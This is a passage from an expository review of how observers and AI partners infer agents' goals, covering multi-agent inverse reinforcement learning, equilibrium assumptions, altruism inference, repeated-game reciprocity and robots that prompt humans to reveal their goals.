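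In one film, an agent that wanted the red gem used a key too early, which locked the gem out of reach. People recognised its goal as soon as it opened the door, even though they could see it would fail. The softmax model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach. Similarly, when an agent spelled "paer", people thought it meant "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which would take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

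The full model was not the best for every kind of mistake. In the gem task, simpler models did slightly better when the agent had taken only a few wrong steps. In the spelling task, softmax did well even on films with planning mistakes, possibly because the agents corrected them within one or two moves. Softmax may therefore be good enough when mistakes are brief and reversible. It did worse in the gem task, where its best-fitting β was 0.125, the lowest value tested. Softmax could account for the agents' mistakes there only by treating their actions as almost random.

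People didn't always notice the mistakes they were allowing for. When the researchers later asked some of them whether the agent had made a mistake, these people detected 81% of the mistakes in the gem films and 70% in the spelling films. They correctly identified action mistakes only 20% of the time. So people can apparently infer a goal from a flawed attempt without being able to say what went wrong.

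The researchers designed the films to show the kinds of mistakes their model includes, so the experiments don't establish that real mistakes fall into these three categories.

### Mistakes that neither partner makes alone

All these models describe the mistakes of a single planner. When A and B went to different sides, neither had made a planning mistake, and a larger search budget wouldn't have helped. An observer can represent this kind of failure only by modelling what each partner expected of the other, as Khan and colleagues' observer did for its two drivers.

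Several recent systems look for mismatches inside a team. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one, an automated coach for teams of two. During practice sessions, the system records the players' actions, and a person labels some of the recordings with what each player intended. From the recordings, the system learns how players with a given intention tend to act, including their mistakes. During the real task, it infers each player's current intention from their actions and interrupts if the two intentions don't fit together. In an experiment with human teams, the coach significantly improved performance.

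Socratic doesn't assume that players are rational. It doesn't need to, because its labels show which intentions went with which actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has no such labels. But Socratic is also given the team's mission from the start, so it never has to infer whether the players are on the same side.

The same is true of work on partners who understand their situation differently. *Are you with me?* (2026) proposes a way to detect such differences from what teammates say to each other. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines pairs of AI agents in which one plans and the other acts. The acting agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still fail because it interprets the situation differently from the planner. The pairs coordinated better when they stated their interpretations and reconciled them, although two agents can agree on something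 false.

A mismatch can go unnoticed while coordination succeeds. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), artificial agents learned to coordinate although they interpreted the same signals differently, but they then failed to learn to coordinate with new partners. An observer who saw only the first partnership would have had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of partners who fail more often than chance. Two language-model agents repeatedly chose between A and B. Each earned 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same. The agents reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, as in level-k reasoning, but with a shared reward.

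An agent does best when its partner reasons exactly one level above or below it. Two level-1 agents each expect the other not to adjust, so both adjust, like two drivers who swerve to the same side to avoid a crash. In the version where agents could see only their partner's last choice, all four pairings one level apart scored the maximum of 75 points, and the other five scored 0. Agents choosing at random would have averaged about 37.

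The researchers then built an agent that estimates its partner's level. It predicts the partner's next move under each of the three levels, tracks which predictions come true, and responds to the move it rates most likely. This lets it adapt to an unfamiliar partner, but it assumes that they share a goal.

An observer who didn't know this would see two agents make the same choice in every round, and could reasonably conclude that they wanted to match. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because two sensible agents who want to differ are behaving like two skilled agents who want to match.

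Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the agents want to differ or to match, and that agents who want to match always succeed. The table compares two assumptions about agents who want to differ. The first is that they choose at random because they have no way to coordinate. The second is that all nine combinations of levels are equally likely, and the five mismatched ones always fail.

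| Rounds with the same choice | Belief that they want to differ, if they choose at random | Belief that they want to differ, if their levels may be mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 36% |
| 5 | 3% | 36% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 36% |

The first observer becomes almost certain of the wrong goal. The second avoids this by considering the mismatch, but more rounds will not change its estimate of 36%, because a mismatched pair and a pair that wants to match produce the same record. To learn more, the observer would have to change the situation, for example by giving one of the agents a new partner who always chooses A. Once the agent noticed the pattern, it would choose B if it wanted to differ and A if it wanted to match.

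## Inferring rewards by assuming that agents are in equilibrium

The two agents who kept making the same choice were each responding sensibly to a wrong prediction of the other. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function for every agent in a group, usually excludes such cases by replacing the assumption that each agent plans well with the assumption that the agents are in equilibrium. In equilibrium, each agent correctly anticipates how the others tend to behave and responds well to it. The observer can then study agents whose rewards conflict or partly overlap without first deciding which agents are on the same team.

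### Nash and quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right. A Nash equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for every agent.

Real agents make mistakes, so most algorithms use a looser version, the quantal response equilibrium. It applies the softmax rule to every agent at once:

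P(agent's action | state) ∝ exp(λ × expected value of the action, given the others' policies)

Here λ is the rationality parameter, written as β in the examples below. The expected value averages over the other agents' likely actions. Those depend in turn on this agent's likely actions, so the probabilities must satisfy the formula for all the agents together. As β grows, the agents' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. A level-k reasoner instead responds to an imagined, simpler opponent, who may behave nothing like the real one.

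The observer looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that if every reward is zero, nobody can gain by acting differently, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. This answer is always available but useless, so researchers usually fix the general form of the rewards and leave only some of the numbers in it unknown.

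### What the algorithms recover

Goktas and colleagues list earlier methods by the kind of equilibrium each assumed. Natarajan and colleagues (2010) assumed that the agents were cooperating, Yu and colleagues (2019) assumed a quantal response equilibrium, and Fu and colleagues (2021) assumed a Nash equilibrium.

Goktas and colleagues propose an algorithm with two competing parts. One adjusts the payoffs to make the observed behaviour look as sensible as possible, and the other searches for agents who could gain by deviating from that behaviour. The algorithm has found a solution when no agent could gain. They applied it to Spanish electricity markets, where it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. But good predictions don't show that the inferred payoffs are the true ones, because different equilibria can produce the same record of behaviour.

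Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, start from the quantal response formula, which they credit to Yu and colleagues. Their algorithm, MAMQL, has three steps:

1. For each agent, estimate the value of every action, averaged over what the other agents tend to do.
2. Adjust these values until the softmax rule reproduces the recorded actions.
3. Subtract the expected value of the next state from the value of each action, which leaves the immediate reward.

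The algorithm produces a policy and a reward function for each agent. Haynam and colleagues tested it on recordings of trained artificial agents in three simulated tasks. In the first, two agents collect gems on a grid. A gem of an agent's own colour is worth 1. A purple gem is worth 6, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same time. The second task is cooking, and the third is four cars crossing a junction. The table shows the average reward the learned policies earned.

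| Policies | Gems (each agent) | Cooking | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents in the recordings | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Yu and colleagues' 2019 method | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also recovered the rewards more accurately than the methods it was compared with. But step 1 limits what it can recover, because the data constrain only the average reward for an action, given what the other agents usually do. If one agent never stood on a purple gem, the other agent's average reward for standing on one would be zero, whether purple gems were worth 6 or 600.

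### A stag hunt with an unknown prize

The purple gems are a version of the stag hunt. In an invented two-player example, each hunter can hunt a hare and always get 1, or hunt a stag. If both hunt the stag, each gets V, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing. The observer knows these rules but not V.

Suppose both hunters take hares. This is a Nash equilibrium however large V is, because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get 0 instead of 1. An observer who assumes only that the hunters are in equilibrium therefore learns nothing about V. An observer who assumes they planned jointly infers that V is at most 1, because they chose a total of 2 from the hares over 2V from the stag. If V is really 3, the second observer is wrong, and both hunters would have been better off hunting the stag together.

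| What the hunters do | Nash equilibrium observer | Joint-planning observer |
|---|---|---|
| Both take hares | V could be anything | V is at most 1 |
| Both hunt the stag | V is at least 1 | V is at least 1 |
| One of each | No V explains it | No V explains it |

Allowing for errors in the joint plan doesn't help much. With β = 1, joint planners would both take hares about 48% of the time if V were 0.5, but less than 2% of the time if V were 3. If V were really 3, an observer who thought these two values equally likely would be 96% sure that it was 0.5 after seeing both agents take hares in a single round.

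The equilibrium observer could learn a little by considering how hunters settle on an equilibrium. If V is 0.5, taking hares is the only equilibrium. If V is 3, the hunters might settle on either hares or the stag. An observer who thinks these two outcomes are equally likely when V is 3 would lower their belief in V = 3 from 50% to 33% after seeing the pair take hares. If the pair keeps taking hares, watching them for longer won't lower it further.

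A quantal response observer can also use the hunters' occasional mistakes. The table shows how often each hunter goes for the stag in equilibrium, assuming that both behave alike.

| Value of V | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.4%, 24% or over 99.9% |

The more reliably the hunters choose, the less we can learn about the stag's value, V, from a long run of hares. At β = 1, they try the stag so often that they can't get stuck on hares when V is 3, so a long run of hares would be good evidence that V is small. At β = 4, they can get stuck, and would then try the stag 2.4% of the time if V were 3 and 1.9% if V were 1. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of choices.

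Observers can learn more from hunters who haven't reached equilibrium yet. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) infers payoffs from how agents adapt to one another. In its model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, it moves each score towards the payoff that action would have earned, given what the others just did, and then chooses its next action by the softmax rule.

Suppose the other hunter has always taken hares, so this hunter's scores are 1 for a hare and 0 for the stag. With β = 2, this hunter tries the stag 12% of the time, whatever V is. The other hunter then goes for the stag once. If each new score is halfway between the old one and the latest payoff, the score for the stag rises to 1.5 if V is 3 but only to 0.5 if V is 1. In the next round, this hunter goes for the stag 73% of the time if V is 3 and 27% if V is 1. An observer can therefore learn more about V from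 the other hunter's one unusual move and this hunter's response than from a thousand rounds in which the other hunter takes hares.

An and Du show that an observer can use such a record to identify the differences between an agent's payoffs, but not their absolute level. The observer also has to assume the right model of how the agents learn.

### Telling altruism from taste

Even a varied record can fit many different rewards. Some of this ambiguity also arises with a single agent. As with the reward for visiting a room described earlier, the observer can't detect a cook's hidden bonus for entering the pantry if a penalty for leaving exactly cancels it, because the bonus then has no effect on behaviour.

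With several agents, there is a second ambiguity, because someone who does what suits a partner may care about the partner or may simply like doing it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two in a formula:

Agent's reward = its own intrinsic reward + altruism × average intrinsic reward of the others

Altruism plays the same role as ρ in Ullman and colleagues' formula for helping and hindering, but here the agent also has rewards of its own. An agent with an altruism of 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as its own.

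Like Gold and Sugden's two perfect altruists, stag hunters with an altruism of 1 can still get stuck hunting hares, because if only one of them switched to the stag, that hunter's own reward would fall from 2 to 1. So an observer who sees them hunt hares can't conclude that they don't care about each other.

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose watching the same agents in different groups. In an invented example, Ana shares an office with Ben on some days and with Cara on others, and decides whether to open the window. An open window is worth 2 to Ben and −2 to Cara. With β = 2, these two explanations of Ana's behaviour predict the following:

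| Explanation | Opens it with Ben | Opens it with Cara |
|---|---|---|
| Ana likes fresh air (worth 1 to her, altruism 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Ana is considerate (worth 0 to her, altruism 0.5) | 88% | 12% |

An observer who saw Ana only with Ben could never tell which explanation was right. Seeing her with Cara too would show which one is right, as long as the observer knows what Ben and Cara like. The observer can learn that only by seeing each of them with different people as well.

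Changing partners also helps with the cook's hidden bonus. The penalty that would exactly cancel the bonus depends on where the cook's actions are likely to lead, which depends partly on the partner. A penalty that cancels the bonus with one partner usually won't cancel it with another, so the observer can rule that penalty out.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this is enough under certain conditions. Suppose a game needs *n* players, *n* + 1 agents are available, and the observer sees each agent in equilibrium in two different groups. The observer can then identify every agent's altruism exactly, and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if and only if changing the group changes the consequences of each action enough. For a two-player game, observing three agents in all three possible pairs can be enough.

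The proof assumes that the observer knows β and the agents' exact policies, and that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. It also assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which is harder to accept when the agents are people. If Ana can care about Ben and Cara to different degrees, she might like fresh air, care nothing for Ben, and care about Cara, which would also produce 88% and 12%.

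Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two ways of inferring rewards from limited data. In the first, the observer works out the quantal response equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and compares it with the record. The stag hunt with V = 3 and β = 4 has more than one such equilibrium, contrary to the researchers' statement that there is only one for given rewards, so an observer using this method may have to guess which equilibrium the agents are in. In the second, the observer estimates the agents' policies from the record, then looks for rewards under which each policy is close to a softmax response to the others. This method avoids having to guess the equilibrium.

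The researchers generated random games for three players drawn from a pool of four agents. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism, scaled so that random guessing gives an error of 1. The researchers didn't extend the two older methods to several groups.

| Method | Watching four groups | Watching one group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Compute the equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
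| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| Yu and colleagues' 2019 method | – | 3.313 |

All the methods had the same total amount of data, so the improvement in the first row came from observing more groups rather than more behaviour. The equilibrium method did well even with one group, perhaps because the simulated agents were in the kind of equilibrium it assumes, but it was less reliable in four-player games. MAMQL's result shows that a method can imitate agents well and still be poor at inferring whether they care about each other.

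This matters if someone uses the inferred rewards to build a partner. In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs took turns working in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one of them with an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, making the partner more altruistic helped the remaining chef almost exactly as much as it would have with the true rewards. With MAMQL's rewards, it didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to provide things the chef didn't want.

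### Testing for coordination before assuming it

An observer can test whether a group's behaviour is consistent with good coordination instead of assuming it. The usual standard is Pareto efficiency, which means that no member could be made better off without making another worse off. If V is 3, it is inefficient for both hunters to take hares, because both would prefer the stag.

The test builds on Afriat's theorem, a result about shoppers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out the theorem for a single agent. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for £5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear, again for £5. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only £4. So the shopper seemed to prefer Monday's basket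 on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices.

In general, a shopper's choices are consistent with maximising some fixed utility if and only if there are numbers *u* and *m* that satisfy this inequality for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*:

*u*(s) ≤ *u*(t) + *m*(t) × (cost of choice *s* − cost of choice *t*, both at the prices on occasion *t*)

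Here *u* is the utility of what the shopper chose on each occasion, and *m*, which must be positive, is how much a little more money would have been worth. A computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist and, if they do, use them to reconstruct a utility function that fits the choices.

*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends the test to a group that shares one budget. The main example is a group of drones trying to stay hidden from a radar. The radar's signal acts as the prices, the drones' manoeuvres are the purchases, and the budget is a limit on how visible the whole group can be. The group passes if the inequalities have a solution for every drone.

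If the inequalities have no solution, the observer can measure how far they would have to be loosened to have one. Measurement noise can make even a perfectly coordinated group fail this test, so Snow and Krishnamurthy simulate the noise to see how much loosening it could require by itself. The observer rejects coordination only if the data require more loosening than that. With a threshold of 5%, the observer will wrongly reject a coordinated group at most 5% of the time, but the test doesn't similarly limit how often they will accept a group that isn't coordinating.

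Passing is also weak evidence of teamwork because the inequalities apply to each agent separately. Two flatmates with their own allowances who never spoke to each other would pass if each shopped consistently. In Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations, the uncoordinated drones moved at random, so the simulations test whether the method can distinguish coordination from randomness, but not whether it can distinguish coordination from several agents who each plan well alone.

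Failing the test doesn't show that the agents are strangers or rivals either. Suppose the two hunters take hares when a hare is worth 1, then hunt the stag together when a hare is worth 2, perhaps because they have learned to trust each other. Joint planners would take the hares only if V were at most 1, and would hunt the stag only if V were at least 2. No V meets both conditions, so the hunters fail the test. An equilibrium observer can explain both choices with any V of at least 2, because the hunters could have wanted the stag both times but been stuck taking hares the first time.

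A group may also fail the test because its members' preferences have changed, or because the analyst is wrong about their shared constraint. If conditions never change, the test may miss a failure to coordinate. Hunters who always take hares will pass as long as a hare is worth 1, because their behaviour would be efficient if V were small.

### Agents who don't know each other's goals

Partners who misjudge each other's goals may not be in equilibrium at all, unlike hunters who are stuck on hares, who at least predict each other correctly. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath addressed this in 2023 with a method that, according to An and Du, uses theory-of-mind reasoning so that the agents don't have to know one another's goals in advance. The observer then has to infer the goals of agents who are themselves inferring what their teammates want.

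In the stag hunt, a hunter's choice can depend as much on what they believe about their partner as on the prize. If a hunter thinks their partner will go for the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag is worth *q* × V to them, so a careful hunter takes a hare whenever *q* × V is below 1, the value of a hare. A hunter who takes a hare might trust their partner completely but have a V of only 0.5, or might have a V of 3 but a *q* of only 25%. An observer can tell these explanations apart if the hunter's belief changes. When *q* is 90%, the hunter will go for the stag if V is 3 but not if it is 0.5.

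Khan and colleagues represent such beliefs explicitly in the level-2 inverse games they used for the two drivers stuck side by side. "Level 2" here means that the observer infers what each agent thinks the others want, not that the agents reason at level 2 in the level-k sense. A level-1 observer assumes that everyone knows everyone's goals, so it infers *n* goals for *n* agents. A level-2 observer infers *n* × *n*, because each agent has its own goal and a guess about each of the others' goals, which makes four for two drivers and 100 for ten.

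In the driving simulation, each car's cost at every moment is

(distance from its target lane)² + 0.5 × (difference from its desired speed)² + 0.1 × (effort)²

The cars must also stay at least 2 metres apart. The lanes are 2 metres wide, and the cars start almost level. Both drivers want the centre of the same lane, so one has to drop back before they can both use it. Each driver replans every 0.3 seconds.

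The observer sees only the cars' positions, with errors of about 10 centimetres, and adjusts its estimates step by step to fit them better. At first it wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the centre of the road. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the problem. They prove that even in a simpler class of games, the observer's error isn't bowl-shaped, so a step-by-step search isn't guaranteed to find the best explanation. They therefore expect several explanations that no small adjustment would improve, and the search could get stuck at one of them. The starting point may also have contributed. The researchers began every estimate at the centre of the road to represent maximum uncertainty, so the observer's early explanation was close to its initial guess.

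### Keeping several explanations open

An observer who reports only the best-fitting explanation can sound certain when the evidence is nearly balanced. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot car that meets another car at a junction. The other driver has only just arrived and hasn't yet committed to going straight or turning left.

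Suppose the driver's movements so far have a probability of 0.30 if the driver is going straight and 0.29 if the driver is turning left. Going straight is the best-fitting explanation, but a robot that relied on it could drive into the path of a car turning left. An observer who started with even odds and used Bayes' rule would be only 51% sure that the driver was going straight, and would have good reason to slow down.

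Calculating these probabilities exactly is too slow for driving, because the observer would have to solve for an equilibrium under every possible goal. Jain and colleagues instead train a neural network on recorded interactions that aren't labeled with the drivers' goals. During training, the network outputs possible goals, a program computes the equilibrium they would lead to, and the network is adjusted so that its goals reproduce the recorded movements. Afterwards it can quickly generate a range of plausible goals without computing any equilibria.

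*Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, used only the cars' movements. The 2026 version adds camera images, which can show a turn signal before the car has moved enough to reveal its goal. In simulated driving, both versions inferred goals more accurately than best-fit methods and led to safer plans.

In Jain and colleagues' simulations, the other driver knows where the robot is going, so the network never has to account for a driver who is wrong about this. Khan and colleagues' observer does account for such mistakes, but commits to one explanation at a time. An observer of the deadlocked cars would need to allow for mistakes and also compare several explanations. Khan and colleagues describe reasoning about competing explanations as an open challenge.

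## When the observer is also a partner

Unlike someone who only watches, a participant acts on what they infer, and the other person responds. If someone wrongly concludes that a partner is a rival and stops cooperating, the partner may stop too, which makes the wrong conclusion look correct.

### One accident between two retaliators

Game theorists study this problem with repeated games in which players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. *Tit-for-tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them competes by accident. In the next round, the other player retaliates while the first goes back to cooperating. The first player retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns retaliating.

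With the payoffs used earlier, two players who take turns retaliating each alternate between earning 8 and −1. They average 3.5 per round, compared with 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both compete. Only another accident can end the cycle, and it may leave them both competing.

*Generous tit-for-tat* sometimes cooperates after the other player competes. The table shows the effect of different levels of generosity, with the same payoffs and assuming no further accidents.

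| Chance of forgiving | Average number of retaliations after one accident | What a player who always competes earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No end | 4.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4 |
| 33% | 2 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 7.0 |

More generosity ends the cycle sooner but also makes exploitation more profitable. At 75% generosity, a player who always competes earns as much as one who cooperates. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found the same tension in a version where players take turns. Grim, a strategy that never cooperates again once the other player has competed, ends up competing forever because someone eventually competes by mistake. A more forgiving strategy does well if it returns to cooperation quickly, but not if cooperation is worth too little or most of the population are exploiters.

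### Telling justified from selfish refusals

Generous tit-for-tat forgives an accident, a justified retaliation and a selfish choice equally often. A player who could tell them apart could forgive the first two without rewarding the third. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator to do this. It chooses the action that maximises

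its own payoff + Σ (another player's payoff × its belief that this player is also a reciprocator)

The sum runs over the other players. At the start, the reciprocator gives each of them a 50% chance of being a reciprocator and divides the rest among the other types, such as selfish players and altruists who always help.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both reciprocators and take turns choosing whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. Giving is worthwhile to a reciprocator if it thinks the probability that the other is also a reciprocator is above one third. The only other types are selfish players and altruists, and 2.5% of moves are accidents. Alice means to give but accidentally keeps her money.

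| Move | Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator | Alice's belief that Bob is a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Alice keeps by accident | 5% | 50% |
| Bob keeps | 5% | 66% |
| Alice gives | 50% | 66% |
| Bob gives | 50% | 98% |

Bob retaliates, as a tit-for-tat player would, because he now thinks Alice is probably selfish. Alice can work out that her move gave him that impression. A reciprocator in his position would also keep, so his refusal doesn't make him look selfish. It even counts slightly in his favour, because it nearly rules out that he is an altruist. So she gives, Bob's belief returns to 50%, and cooperation resumes after one retaliation.

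If Alice ignored what Bob believed about her, she would expect him to give if he were a reciprocator. His refusal would lower her belief that he is one to 5%, and she would keep too, this time on purpose. That would confirm Bob's suspicion. Since both remember the whole history, they could stay in conflict longer than two tit-for-tat players, who react only to the last move.

Working out what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks could go on forever. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each player calculate what an outsider would believe after seeing only what both players saw. This works as long as the players did see the same thing. In one set of simulations, players never met the same partner twice but could watch everyone else's interactions. Reciprocators could sustain cooperation even when more than 20% of actions were accidents, but selfish players took over when players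 misperceived actions at a rate of only 7.5%. A misperception is harder to repair because the players disagree about what happened without knowing it.

The researchers also let reciprocators compete against established strategies, including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Forgiver, in simulated populations where successful strategies spread. Without reciprocators, players who always competed were the most common unless accidents were rare and games were long. Adding reciprocators let cooperation survive more frequent accidents and shorter games. These simulations show which strategies would spread, not how people respond to an accident. They also give the reciprocator an advantage, because its initial list of possible types includes every type it will meet.

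A partner who is also learning is harder to identify than one with a fixed strategy. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied a player that estimates how often its opponent cooperates after each kind of move, then copies the opponent's most probable response. In their games, competing also depletes a shared resource, which makes later cooperation worth less. The player competed well against many fixed strategies and did best in populations without ordinary tit-for-tat. But when two such players meet, their beliefs never settle, because neither has a fixed strategy to discover.

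### Working out who is doing what

Even partners who trust each other have to divide up the work. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this called Bayesian Delegation and tested it in small simulated kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*, where agents chop food, put it on plates and deliver it, all without communicating. The agents know they all receive the same reward, so each only has to infer what the others are working on.

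The method has five steps:

1. List every way of allocating the agents to the available sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato and chopping lettuce, there are four: one agent on each, the same with the agents swapped, both on the tomato, or both on the lettuce.
2. Give each allocation a prior. Allocations that include a sub-task nobody can start yet get zero, and those with sub-tasks that can be finished sooner get more.
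3. After each move, update by inverse planning: P(allocation | moves) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(agent's move | its sub-task), using the softmax rule for each agent.
4. Pick the most probable allocation. If it gives the agent its own sub-task, the agent plans a best response to what it expects the others to do. If it puts several agents on the same sub-task, the agent uses joint planning and carries out its own part.
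5. Repeat after every move, and reset the priors when a sub-task is completed or a new one becomes available.

Suppose all four allocations start at 25%, a step towards an agent's own ingredient is worth 1 more than a step towards the other, and β is 2. If one agent steps towards the tomato and the other towards the lettuce, the probability that they have divided the work that way rises to 78%. Both agents see the same moves, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking.

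Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of time steps, with a limit of 100, so lower is better. The last column shows the average when each agent worked with one of the other kinds.

| Agent | Two of the same kind | Three of the same kind | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
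| Starts with equal priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two agents, updating beliefs saved only about two steps, so much of the method's success came from good priors and the ability to share a sub-task. Updating mattered more with three agents and when a recipe could be completed in several orders. Agents that didn't update sometimes got stuck with one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down. With Bayesian Delegation, one agent could give way and break the deadlock.

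The advantage with unfamiliar partners was small, and those partners were programs, not people. Bayesian Delegation did help the weakest partners. Two agents that ignored each other took 71.1 steps, but replacing one of them with a Bayesian Delegation agent reduced this to 58.9.

The researchers also showed 45 people six scenes of two agents cooking and asked what each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation's inferences were closer to people's answers than those of any of the simpler agents. Agents using the method still had trouble recognising when their own part of a shared sub-task was finished. For example, an agent that had passed ingredients across a counter for its partner to chop couldn't tell that it was free to start something else.

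### An agent's own moves as evidence

Bayesian Delegation treats an agent's own moves as evidence of how the team has divided the work, just as an outside observer would. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, point out that this can mislead an assistant trying to infer what someone wants. An assistant that has been standing still may conclude that the person's goal doesn't require its help.

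For example, suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a person needs help or doesn't. In a good joint plan, the assistant would stand still on 10% of turns if the person needed help and on 50% of turns if they didn't. If the assistant waits for three turns to learn more and counts its own waiting as evidence, its belief that the person needs help falls from 50% to under 1%, even if the person did nothing informative.

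The assistant stood still because it was uncertain, so its stillness is not evidence of the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore count only the person's moves as evidence. An outside observer can reasonably count both agents' moves if both know the goal and are following the same plan.

Participants should still consider their own moves. To understand why Bob retaliated, Alice needed to remember her accidental refusal. She could infer from it what Bob probably believed about her, but not what kind of player he was.

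### Prompting a revealing move

A participant can also create evidence that an outside observer would have to wait for. When Alice gave after Bob's refusal, she offered to resume cooperation and also tested whether he was selfish, since a selfish player would have given nothing back.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that looks for such tests. It has a list of goals a person might have and ways they might pursue each one, and it searches for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would act differently. It measures how informative a situation is by adding up the differences between the expected actions for every pair of goals.

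In a cooking task, a robot and a person take turns, and only the person knows whether they are making salad or stew. The robot can first fetch the ingredients the two dishes share, which are useful either way, and leave the person to put the kale in a bowl for salad or in a pan for stew. The robot plans several moves ahead and weighs how much the person's next move would reveal about the dish against the risk of doing something unhelpful.

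Ghose and colleagues tested the robot in simulation on 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted a move.

| Method | Average number of extra steps |
|---|---|
| Guides the person to decision points | 0.7 |
| Seeks the largest change in its beliefs | 7.0 |
| Looks for decision points but ignores earlier moves | 9.5 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The method usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through a meal, earlier than the other methods did. But the comparison doesn't show how Bayesian Delegation would perform in the kitchens it was designed for. The researchers had to adapt it to turn-taking, and their task ruled out one of its main strengths, letting two agents share a sub-task.

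The people in these tests were also simulated, and followed recipes from the robot's list. In two demonstrations with a real robot, one of the researchers played the human partner. The robot took one extra step while making a kale and tomato smoothie and three while making a parfait, compared with ten extra steps each time for Bayesian Delegation.

The same approach worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person didn't want to reveal their goal. The robot let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a decision point. It then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went next. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot caught it in 27 steps on average, 24 fewer than a robot that only tried to get closer.

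In both tasks, the robot knew from the start whether the person was a partner or an opponent. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people always act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goal. Ruling out mistakes is especially risky at a decision point, because the robot has arranged for one move to provide most of the evidence. Suppose salad and stew are equally likely and the person absent-mindedly puts the kale in the pan. An observer that ruled out mistakes would be certain the person was making stew. One that allowed for a mistake 5% of the time would be 95% sure and could still change its mind when the person started adding things to the bowl.

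Even a deliberate move may be a response to the robot. A person might go along with making stew because they think the robot has started it, or use the pan for now because the robot is standing in front of the bowl. The more the robot influences someone, the more it has to consider whether their next move shows what they wanted or how they adapted.

### Adding instructions to actions

People usually tell partners some of what they want. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) extended inverse planning so that an outside observer infers goals from instructions as well as actions. In their task, a person and a robot share the goal of getting one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. The person gives an instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

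The observer works out the team's best plan for each gem and picks out the important things the robot would have to do. A language model, GPT-3, then estimates how likely the person would be to describe those actions in the words they used. The observer combines this with the softmax probabilities of the team's moves:

P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan for that goal) × Π P(action | plan for that goal)

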